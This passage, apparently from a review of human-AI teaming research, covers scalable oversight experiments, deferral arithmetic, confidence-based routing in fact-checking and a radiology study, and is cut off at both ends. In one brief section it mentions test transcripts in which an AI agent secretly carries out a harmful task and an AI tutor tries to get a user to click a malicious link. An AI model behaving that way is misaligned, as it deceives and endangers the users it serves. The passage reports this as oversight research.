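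Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 81.0%, 66.7% and then 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, the share of people who believed their solution was correct was 34.6 points higher than the share who were right, and the share who thought they could prove it was about 21 points higher. People apparently had less confidence in their ability to check the answer than in the answer itself, but still too much.

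This is a small pilot study and can only suggest a pattern. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, all volunteers from one institution, so a single answer can move a result by three to five percentage points. The study had no control group or significance tests. The questions about belief and proof went only to people who had used ChatGPT, while the accuracy figures cover submitted answers in general, so part of the gap may come from comparing different people.

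The study also did not measure how often people detected errors. Hümmer and colleagues asked people whether they could prove a solution, but did not give them a mix of right and wrong solutions to sort. A direct test would compare the number of errors people predict they will catch with the number they do catch.

### How recognisable a weak area has to be

A person can act on a disclosed weakness only if they can recognize the cases it covers before they know the answer. The card in the traffic-light study listed the assistant's accuracy as 62% on photographs with one to four traffic lights, but a person has to finish the task to know that a photograph belongs to this category.

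The card also showed that the assistant missed traffic lights more often than it reported ones that weren't there, which was a more useful hint. About half the photographs contained a light, so the assistant's "no" would be right about 74% of the time and its "yes" about 83%. Participants would have had to work out these percentages from the table.

The rules in the course were often no easier to apply. One of them covered "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which describes almost any photograph in the set. If people learned anything about the clusters, they may have learned more from the examples than from the wording of the rules. In an earlier study by members of the same team, participants had to describe the machine's weak and strong areas themselves. Only half did so accurately, and that half performed significantly better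 than the rest.

How precisely a person needs to recognise a weak area depends on what they can do once they are there. Let *w* be the assistant's accuracy inside the weak area and *s* its accuracy outside, with *r* again the chance that a redone answer is right. Suppose that the person redoes every question that seems to belong to the weak area, and that a share *q* of those questions really do. Redoing them raises combined accuracy only if

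*q* > (*s* − *r*) / (*s* − *w*)

In the study by Cabrera and colleagues, *s* was 95% and *w* averaged 30% across the two weak areas. If unaided people were equally accurate on all the birds, *r* would be 81% and *q* would need to be only about 22%, so people could follow a very loose description and still gain accuracy. On the hotel reviews, where *r* was about 55%, at least 62% of the reviews they picked out would have to be weak cases, because redoing an ordinary review by mistake would lower accuracy more than redoing a weak one would raise it.

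The experiment removed this difficulty by attaching the warning to each affected item, which makes *q* equal to 1. A real system can do the same when software can detect the category, for example by counting exclamation marks. Redoing those items then helps whenever *r* is higher than *w*.

GPT-3.5's weakest subjects on the exam were easy to recognise, since anyone can tell a machine-learning question from a marketing question. But it was still right on about 43% of questions in those subjects, and people averaged 53% overall. Even if people also averaged 53% in those subjects, redoing every question themselves would raise accuracy there by only about ten percentage points. Redoing marketing questions would lower accuracy by about 32 points.

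## Question answering with language models, where people answer what they know and defer on the rest

Someone who can't tell where an assistant is weak often knows which questions they can answer themselves. If they answer those and accept the assistant's answers to the rest, the person and the assistant together can be more accurate than either alone, even if the person never catches a machine error. This may explain much of an early and influential success in pairing people with a language model.

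### Chatting with an unreliable model

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) studied how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hired people to answer four-option questions while chatting with a language model that was often wrong. Some questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. Others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Both the participants and the model had the story, but participants had only five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read it in full.

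Four people on each task answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Story questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model in its best setting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

In its best setting, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and gave the answer from the version that a scoring model rated highest. The pair still beat it by about ten points on both tasks, unlike the average pair in the 2024 meta-analysis. On the exam questions, the person and the model were equally accurate alone and 18 points more accurate together.

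The participants' notes describe a lot of checking. On exam questions, they learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation each time, to see whether the answers were consistent. For the stories, they asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer, or searched the text for a distinctive word from the model's response.

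The sample was very small. Bowman and colleagues had removed one of the original five people from each task for doing too well without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). Removing them made it harder to observe cases where the model fails to help. Participants saw the right answer after every question, which few real users do, but their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. The model also made people more confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54%, slightly below their accuracy, to 80%, slightly above it.

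### How deferring raises accuracy without catching an error

Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation for the result on exam questions: people often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and deferred to the model if they didn't. People sent an average of 4.52 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.60 in those that ended in a wrong one. They did best when they asked the model nothing. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the gap was wider, at 3.61 messages against 5.80.

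This evidence is indirect. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong no matter how well they checked. But the arithmetic shows the strategy could have produced the gain.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 60. The guesses add 15 right answers, so the person scores 55% alone. The model also scores 55%, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person answers the 40 known questions and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, 33 of those 60 are right, so the pair scores 73%.

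The person answers the 40 questions they know and takes the model's answers to the other 60. The model is wrong on 27 of those 60, and the person accepts all 27 wrong answers. It would also have been wrong on 18 of the 40 known questions, but the person never used its answers to them. The pair therefore gains accuracy even though the person detects none of the errors in the answers they take from the model.

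The same calculation gives 75.6%, close to the 75.4% that Bowman's participants scored. Someone who scores 57.2% on four-option questions by either knowing or guessing must know about 43% of the answers. They would reach 75.6% by deferring on the remaining 57% to a model that is right 57.2% of the time. Some of this match must be luck, because the calculation ignores people's partial knowledge and the better answers they may get by questioning the model well. Still, the checking described in the notes may have added little on these questions.

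More generally, let *k* be the share of questions that the person believes they know, and *c* the share of those that they get right. If the model has accuracy *a* on every kind of question, then

combined accuracy = *k*·*c* + (1 − *k*)·*a*

The gain over the model alone is *k*(*c* − *a*), so it shrinks as the model improves. The table shows this for the pair in the example, where *k* is 40%.

| Model alone | Pair, if all the person's "known" answers are right | Pair, if 95% of them are right | Pair, if 80% of them are right |
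|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 73% | 71% | 65% |
| 75% | 85% | 83% | 77% |
| 95% | 97% | 95% | 89% |

If a model is right 95% of the time and the person's knowledge is perfect, the pair reaches 97%. If the person's "known" answers are only 95% right, the pair does no better than the model alone, and below that the person makes the result worse. Recchia and colleagues therefore don't expect the strategy to provide useful supervision of more capable models, which will make fewer errors that a person could correct.

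The person could also try to check the model's answers to the 60 questions they can't answer, but not knowing the answers limits how much checking can help. Suppose they reject half of the 27 wrong answers and a tenth of the 33 right ones, and guess among the other three options each time. They correct a third of the errors they reject, or 4.5 on average, but lose all 3.3 of the right answers they reject, because the three remaining options are all wrong. Accuracy rises by about one point. If the model were right 95% of the time, rejecting right and wrong answers at the same rates would lower accuracy by about five points.

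The idea that people answer what they know and defer on the rest explains the story questions less well. Recchia and colleagues argue that people had little knowledge of their own to answer from, because nobody knew the stories in advance or had time to read them. Conversations on this task were also about as long before right answers (4.53 messages on average) as before wrong ones (4.54).

That argument is a little too strong. People working alone scored 48.6%, well above the 25% they would get by guessing, so they must have found some answers by skimming. But even if people using the model had found just as many themselves, deferring to it on the rest would have brought them to only about 72%, compared with the 76.8% they achieved. Part of the difference may come from asking the model better questions, and part probably comes from checking, since participants could compare the model's answers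 with the story.

### Questions that people could hardly answer alone

Recchia and colleagues next tried questions that people would know little about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants recorded their best guess, chatted with GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. They could not look anything up, but the instructions recommended the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had found helpful.

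People were right 55% of the time before chatting with the model, and the model was right 75% of the time when asked directly. After the chat, people scored 69%, significantly worse than if they had copied the model's direct answers. Half of the participants also saw the model's arguments for both options before chatting. They scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's 75%.

Someone who scores 55% on two-option questions knows only about one answer in ten. Even if these participants had recognised exactly which answers they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, they would have scored only 77.5%, so they could do much better than the model only by catching its mistakes.

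Across both groups, participants ended with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions in its replies, pieced together the right answer from several of them, or both.

But people's overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were also wrong on about 18% of the questions the model had answered correctly. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so to improve on it, people had to reject its wrong answers at more than three times the rate of its right ones. They rejected them at only about twice the rate.

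The arguments for both options seem to have made people more accurate when the model was wrong, with no clear loss when it was right. This comes from an exploratory analysis, though, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw the arguments for both options and those who didn't.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Participants in that experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and had no independent source. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the web. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, and paid them $17.50 per question. Participants gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, before giving a final estimate. They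 knew that the model was usually but not always right.

Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did research without the questions. The difference is not significant, and neither group was more accurate than the model, which was right 75% of the time. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

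Both reading the model's answer and doing research made people more confident in the answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they could partly tell them apart. But many participants who found no evidence against the model's answer took that as support for it. One who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

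People who research an answer and find nothing that contradicts it can reasonably become somewhat more confident in it. Suppose a person is 75% sure of each of 100 answers, 25 of which are wrong, and through research discovers that ten of those are wrong without coming to doubt any right ones. Of the remaining 90 answers, 75 are right, so the person should now be 83% sure of each. But their average confidence in the 25 wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%, because it drops to zero for the ten they discovered.

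In the experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers rose instead. Offering 39 of the participants an extra $15 for each right answer did not prevent the rise among them. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. People who started out trusting the model too little might show some of the same rise.

Recchia and colleagues also asked ten people to research the same questions on the web without seeing the model's answers. These people were right 73% of the time, about as often as the model alone or people who had both the model and the web. If the web researchers' mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, at least one of the two would have been right on 93% of questions. Unless the mistakes overlapped heavily, people who saw the model's answer first missed a large opportunity to be more accurate.

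Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers. Another two scored 50% and 58%. The group was too small for firm conclusions, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

In both experiments, Recchia and colleagues tested only simple ways of helping people, on questions with two options, and they write that little can be concluded from the results about scalable oversight in general. They also expect that confirmation bias may be weaker when the judges are experts or the answers are easier to evaluate. Few of their freelancers had worked in law or medicine, and 20 minutes is little time to learn enough about either field to overrule a plausible argument.

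### Quiz experts who beat both the machines and themselves

People with more relevant knowledge have done better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran 24 quiz matches in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. Other people had built the agents from language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The players formed nine teams, and each team chose two agents before a game. The players knew the agents only by nickname and performance in earlier rounds.

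In one part of each match, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw each agent's answer, explanation and stated confidence, and chose a final answer.

| | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.6% |
| One of the team's two agents, picked at random | 59.2% |
| The better of the two agents on each question | 77.5% |
| Players' final answer | 81.4% |

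The players' final answers were more accurate than their own first answers, a typical agent's answers, and those of a hypothetical judge who always knew which of the two agents to follow. On 80.5% of questions, the players or at least one agent had the right answer at the start. The players' final score was slightly higher than that, so they must sometimes have worked out a right answer that neither they nor the agents had first given.

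Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7% of their opportunities to replace their own wrong answer with an agent's right one (under-reliance) and gave up a right answer for an agent's wrong one 1.5% of the time (over-reliance).

This definition of over-reliance leaves out teams that had no right answer to give up. When players had no answer or were unsure of theirs, which was about half the time, they accepted an agent's answer in 96.3% of cases, and that answer was right 73.4% of the time. About 13% of all final answers were therefore wrong ones that unsure players had accepted from an agent, which is over-reliance in the ordinary sense.

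These players seem to have used much the same strategy as Bowman's participants. If they had kept all their right answers and followed a randomly chosen agent on everything else, they would have scored about 77%, assuming the agents were as accurate on those questions as on the rest. The other five points or so of their score would then have come from choosing well between the agents and working out new answers.

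Expertise probably helps people check an agent's answers. A player who can't recall a name may recognise it when an agent suggests it, and can then test it against the clues in the question. A freelancer with no legal training can't test an argument about hearsay in the same way. Experts may also be better at judging which of their own answers to trust, and these players kept 98% of their correct ones.

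The matches also gave players advantages unrelated to expertise. With two agents, teams could treat a disagreement as a sign of a possible error. Teams changed their answer 82% of the time when both agents gave the same right answer, but only 45% of the time when the agents disagreed. Players also had several rounds to learn which agents to trust. When the agents disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 87.5% over the rounds, although the topics also changed between rounds. Committing to an answer before seeing the machine's can't explain the difference between the studies, because Recchia's participants did that too.

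In another part of the match, agents could answer on their own, and a team could silence an agent it didn't trust. Teams did so up to 30% more often on topics such as music and spatial reasoning, where the agents were weaker. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points this way than they would have by leaving their agents active. But teams made 73% of these decisions later than was ideal, often after the agent had already lost them points.

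Even experts were prone to confirmation bias. When one agent repeated the players' wrong answer and the other had the right one, the players failed to adopt the right answer 60.7% of the time. When both agents agreed on a wrong answer, players abandoned a right one more than 10% of the time, up from 1.5%.

The study can't show how much of the teams' success came from expertise, because no novices played the same matches and the researchers did not vary the number of agents or the amount of practice. The question writers also deliberately exploited the different weaknesses of people and machines, which makes it easier for the two to complement each other than it would be in most work. The players' first answers earned no points, so 42.6% may understate how well they could do alone.

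The teams' accuracy of 81.4% was also only slightly higher than that of the strongest of the 16 agents, which was right on about 80% of the questions. If every team had worked with an agent that was right 95% of the time, keeping their own answers could have helped players only where those answers were more than 95% reliable.

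## Fact-checking in which the machine's confidence decides what people check

In the quiz matches, players decided for themselves when to trust an agent. Routing replaces that judgement with a rule. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such a rule on the fact-checking task mentioned earlier. Under their rule, people rate only the sentences on which the assistant's confidence is low, and no one checks its verdicts on the rest.

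The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned the task from human demonstrations. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict of accurate or inaccurate.

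Another 475 people, recruited online, rated the sentences without seeing the assistant's output. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the assistant. Each sentence received about 5.5 ratings, and the majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. (The paper's appendix puts that figure at 84.7%, which is still below the assistant's accuracy.)

### How repeated sampling produces a confidence score

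A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can reach different verdicts on the same sentence. Jain and colleagues ran the assistant 50 times per sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors, which left about 33 on average. They used the most common verdict as the assistant's answer and the share of remaining runs that reached it as its confidence. With only two possible verdicts, confidence ranges from 50% to 100%.

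People rated a sentence if the assistant's confidence was 0.62 or lower. For example, if 33 runs split 20 to 13, confidence is 0.61 and people rate the sentence. If they split 21 to 12, confidence is 0.64 and the assistant's verdict stands.

The assistant's confidence was fairly well calibrated. When its confidence was 80%, for example, about 80% of its answers were right. Good calibration makes it easier to choose the confidence threshold below which people take over. People who are right about 70% of the time should take over when the assistant's confidence drops below roughly 70%. In the experiment, a range of thresholds below 74% gave better results than the assistant alone, and 62% was among the best. But Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain on new sentences would probably be somewhat smaller.

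Besides calibration, routing needs discrimination, which means that confidence is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An assistant that is right on 69% of questions and reports 69% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to find its errors. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 if confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 if it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

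### What people added on 280 sentences, and what it cost

With this threshold, the 280 low-confidence sentences went to human raters. The assistant was right on about 169 of them and the raters' majority verdict was right on about 200, so using the human verdicts added about 30 right answers. This raised accuracy across all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%, a statistically significant gain of 1.6 percentage points.

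The table compares these sentences with the rest. The accuracies in the top row follow from the overall figures.

| The assistant's confidence | Sentences | Assistant | People (majority verdict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |

Routing helped because the assistant's accuracy fell by about 32 points on the low-confidence sentences, while people's fell by only 11. People made these first ratings without seeing the assistant's verdict, so they were redoing the task and the verdict could not mislead them.

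Each extra right answer took roughly two hours of human work, by a calculation from figures in Jain and colleagues' paper, which does not report this number itself. People rated the 280 sentences about 5.5 times each, for a total of about 1,540 ratings. At about 25 ratings an hour, this took about 61 hours and produced 30 more right answers.

The true time may be longer, because the rate of 25 ratings an hour covers easy sentences as well as hard ones. In later experiments limited to sentences on which the machine was less confident, people averaged about 14 ratings an hour, although most of them had help that slowed them down. At that rate, each additional correct answer would take about three and a half hours.

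Much of the checking time goes to asking several people about each sentence. In a later round, individual raters without help were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences. One unaided rating per sentence would add about 19 right answers in 11 hours, or one every 35 minutes. The other 50 hours would add only about 11 more, or one every four and a half hours. These figures come from different groups of people, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that the first rating adds many more right answers per hour than the rest.

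Without routing, checking would have taken people far longer and the results would have been less accurate. People spent roughly another 360 hours rating the other 1,638 sentences and were right on about 1,350 of them, while the assistant was right on about 1,510.

### What to show the people who check

The assistant was less accurate than people on the sentences it sent them, so showing them its work could easily mislead them. But its searches might be useful even when its verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help. Eight saw different combinations of the assistant's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a "debate", in which one output gave reasons the sentence was accurate and another gave reasons it was inaccurate.

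The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| What people saw | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

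Seeing the assistant's reasoning along with its verdict helped people most when the assistant was right and misled them most when it was wrong. Compared with people who had no help, they got about 25 more right answers on the 169 sentences the assistant had judged correctly and about 18 fewer on the other 111. When the assistant was wrong, people who saw its verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning were also significantly less accurate than those without help, while people who saw only the verdict were not. All these groups had read warnings that the assistant could be wrong.

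Search results and quotations alone helped less when the assistant was right, but did no harm when it was wrong. One reason may be that a wrong verdict can rest on good sources, so a person who reads the quotations without the verdict can reach a different conclusion. The quotations also had to be copied word for word from the web pages, so the assistant could choose misleading passages but could not invent them.

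Neither search results without selected quotations nor the debate made a significant difference. People in the debate condition had about twice as much to read as people in any other condition, and may have ignored the debate.

The evidence that verdicts cause over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations raise overall accuracy. People who saw reasoning and verdicts were less accurate when the assistant was wrong (p < 0.001). The overall gain from quotations (p = 0.023) was one of nine comparisons with the group that had no help, and it would not be significant after a standard correction for that many tests. Accuracy with quotations alone was also not significantly higher than with quotations, reasoning and verdicts together.

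According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase over-reliance in another fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026). The thesis adds that participants often used the evidence to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

Paying for accuracy did not solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Among people offered the bonus, those who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts were still significantly less accurate on the sentences it got wrong than those who had no help. The bonus did make unaided people more accurate on those sentences (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without it), which suggests that effort matters more when people have no verdict to rely on.

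### When the raters had more practice

Jain and colleagues repeated the condition in which people saw quotations, this time with 264 people, including some who had taken part before, to get majority verdicts. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, about 67 more sentences than the assistant got right. Using these verdicts brought accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, significantly above the 89.3% achieved by sending sentences to people without help.

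People shown quotations made about 15 ratings an hour. At 5.5 ratings per sentence, this comes to roughly 104 hours, or about an hour and a half per correct answer gained. The quotations slowed each rating but added enough correct answers to reduce the time spent per answer gained.

Some of this improvement probably came from practice, because the 89.3% comes from the first round of ratings. When the researchers later collected new ratings from the same pool, individuals working without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Sending the 280 sentences to these more practised people gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%, even with fewer ratings per sentence. Practice alone could therefore account for half or more of the two-point difference.

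By this stage, quotations no longer made a significant difference. Practised people were right about the 280 sentences 74.1% of the time without help, but only 70.0% of the time when they saw everything the assistant produced, including verdicts and confidence scores, which is a significant drop. Their accuracy did not change significantly when they saw reasoning and verdicts without confidence scores.

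The pattern makes sense if practised people are better at finding sources themselves. They would gain less from the assistant's searches and could lose more accuracy by following its verdicts. An assistant that is right 60.5% of the time on these sentences will usually make someone who is right 74% of the time less accurate if it moves their answers closer to its own.

Routing still improved overall accuracy, because every group of practised people was more accurate than the assistant on these sentences. Even with the most harmful form of help, overall accuracy was 88.9%, about one percentage point above the assistant alone. But a designer who tested help only on beginners would have kept a feature that did nothing or made results worse once people had practice.

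### A follow-up with a smaller gain

Jain and colleagues used one kind of task and one assistant. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) applied a similar method to 1,586 questions from eight sources. These included factual questions that need a web search, long stories, logic puzzles, graduate-level science, and transcripts that people had to check for suspicious behavior by an AI system. The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

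The model answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. Three to five people also answered each question. The researchers used 634 questions to adjust the confidence scores and choose thresholds, then measured accuracy on the other 952, which avoids the bias of choosing and testing a threshold on the same data.

GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of those questions, and the majority answer among people was right on 49.9%. The best routing rules raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four answers. The study could not distinguish a gain this small from chance, and the researchers estimate that it had only about a 5% probability of detecting one.

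People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have raised accuracy only to about 78%. The rules that Xu and colleagues tested achieved less than a twentieth of that gain, because the model's confidence did not predict which questions people would get right.

On the suspicious-behaviour transcripts, the model's confidence predicted its errors almost no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5. In one set, where an AI agent sometimes secretly carried out a harmful task, GPT-5-mini was right only 59% of the time but remained highly confident. People caught some cases it missed, especially those resembling everyday fraud, but a rule based on confidence would rarely send them those cases.

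Confidence was more informative on other questions, but this did not help much. Xu and colleagues looked separately at 122 test questions on which the model's confidence was particularly low for the type of task. GPT-5-mini was right on only 37.7% of them, well below its overall accuracy, so low confidence did identify questions the model tended to get wrong. But the majority of people were right on only 35.2%. In the fact-checking experiment, people could take over where the assistant did poorly, but on these questions they mostly did poorly too.

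### Why two suggestions raised accuracy without catching many errors

To make people more useful on the questions where the model had low confidence, Xu and colleagues showed them the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. At first glance, people seem to have used the model's help to correct its mistakes.

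The table separates the results for the 46 questions the model answered correctly from those for the 76 it answered wrongly. The counts come from the study's percentages and show how an average person would have done.

| | The model's right answers lost (of 46) | The model's errors corrected (of 76) | Total right (of 122) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| Person without help | 26 | 15 | 35 |
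| Person shown two answers | 18 | 19 | 47 |

With the two suggestions, people correctly answered about eight questions that the model had right and that people working alone would have got wrong. They also corrected about four more of the model's errors, but that difference is not statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore came from people accepting answers that were already right. Using the model's answers without human review would have been almost as accurate on these questions.

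People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model's answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but not well enough to gain much. Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance. It would not count as over-reliance under the stricter test that Jain and colleagues used, because people shown the suggestions did no worse when the model was wrong than people without help. The suggestions may have kept some people from finding a right answer while leading others to one.

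Suggestions seem to have helped most when they made an answer easier to verify. In a long story, for example, a suggested answer gave readers something specific to look for. On tedious questions, such as evaluating a deeply nested logical expression, people could accept a wrong suggestion instead of working through the question carefully.

Xu and colleagues also tried dividing each question into smaller ones. The model answered those it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the model combined the results. On 20 low-confidence factual questions, this method got 11 right, compared with nine for the majority answer of people working without help and six for the model alone. Many of these questions required several facts in sequence, which people could look up one at a time.

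The same method failed on all 17 transcripts of possible deception. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided the transcript into ten questions about topics such as weeds and groundcover. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people were never asked about it and could not catch the error.

### What could explain the difference between the studies

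The two experiments differ most obviously in how well people did compared with the assistant. In the fact-checking experiment, the majority of people were seven points less accurate than the assistant overall but 11 points more accurate on the sentences they received. In the follow-up, they were 19 points less accurate overall and still slightly behind on the low-confidence questions. The larger gap was partly intended, since Xu and colleagues looked for tasks on which AI systems were much better than people without specialist training.

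The kind of question probably matters too, because a web search is more likely to settle whether a sentence is true than to settle a graduate-level chemistry problem. In the follow-up, three of the four answers gained came from the factual search questions, where routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. That gain is close to the 1.6 points Jain and colleagues found, but three answers are far too few to show that the two results agree.

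People's mistakes may also have overlapped more with the machine's in the follow-up, because participants could use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. Anyone who consulted a chatbot may have copied the kind of error GPT-5-mini was making.

The difference in how the teams calculated confidence seems a less likely explanation. Jain and colleagues used agreement between repeated answers, while the follow-up mainly used the model's stated confidence. When Xu and colleagues tried agreement on their own data, it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than stated confidence did, and it was no better than chance on the suspicious-behaviour transcripts.

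A newer study suggests that choosing tasks on which people are nearly as accurate as the machine would not be enough. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements on 3,957 items, including factual questions, unsafe plans by AI agents and possible deception. The majority answer from three people was right on 62.5% of items, close to the 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so always choosing whichever was right would have given 78.0% accuracy.

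Real routing rules achieved almost none of this. Shi and colleagues compared 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, adjustment method and source of human answers. Even when they used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better party alone. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, so it gave some information about its errors. But a useful rule must send people the errors they would correct without also sending the many low-confidence answers they would make worse.

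Showing people the model's likely answers didn't help them correct its mistakes. Shi and colleagues gave raters three candidate answers in random order, without saying which one the model preferred. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the majority answer from unaided raters was right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for raters who saw the candidates. The researchers treat this as an observational comparison, so the candidates may not have caused the whole difference. Even when the model's first choice was wrong and the right answer was on the list, raters seldom picked the right one. On one of the deception tasks, only 11% of those who picked a listed answer chose correctly.

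## Radiologists who read images with a machine's opinion

Routing let the people in Jain's fact-checking experiment skip most sentences. Doctors seldom have that option, because most AI products for radiology support a doctor's reading instead of replacing it. Hospitals can still show a doctor the machine's opinion on every image, or use that opinion to decide how much human reading each image gets.

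### A chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested the first arrangement in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The paper first appeared in 2023, and the August 2026 version covers 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The radiologists diagnosed past patients drawn from a pool of 324 in Stanford University's healthcare system.

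The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It uses only the X-ray and gives a probability for each finding. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw these probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). In the largest group, each radiologist read X-rays from different patients under each of the four combinations. Another 33 radiologists read X-rays from the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray. The remaining 35 read X-rays from 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it.

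Most findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest specialists to estimate the probability of each finding, and counted a finding as present if their average estimate was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with those specialists. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it.

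The specialists judged these findings present in only about 15% of cases, so a doctor who never reported either would be right about 85% of the time. The share of right answers is therefore a poor measure of skill, and the paper instead compares readers by AUROC, which measures how well their probabilities separate cases with the finding from cases without it. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of the AI's probabilities and a radiologist's would have scored 0.88, so using both could have improved on the AI alone.

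The radiologists did not achieve that gain. The table shows how each kind of extra information changed their readings.

| | X-ray only | Change with the AI | Change with clinical history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the radiologist's probability and the AI's | 21.2 points | −4.0 | −0.1 |
| Gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict | 22.6 points | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Time per patient | 154 seconds | +6 | +8 |

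Radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but this brought them no closer to the specialists' verdict. The 0.3-point change is indistinguishable from zero. Reading also took about 4% longer with the AI. Clinical history improved the estimates by a small but significant amount. Bonuses for accuracy made no clear difference to these results.

How the AI compares with radiologists depends on the standard used to judge accuracy. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the specialists' verdict with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. The main result, that the AI brought little or no average improvement, held under every standard they tried.

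In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the data for all 15 findings on which the AI gave a prediction. Radiologists were right 90.1% of the time without the AI and 90.6% with it. Most of the findings are rare, so answering "absent" every time would score higher, at roughly 94%.

Martin mainly studied which radiologists benefit from the AI. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy also gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation. This fits the idea that people need to know when to trust themselves, but the association doesn't prove that better calibration causes the gain.

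### Why a more accurate opinion did not help

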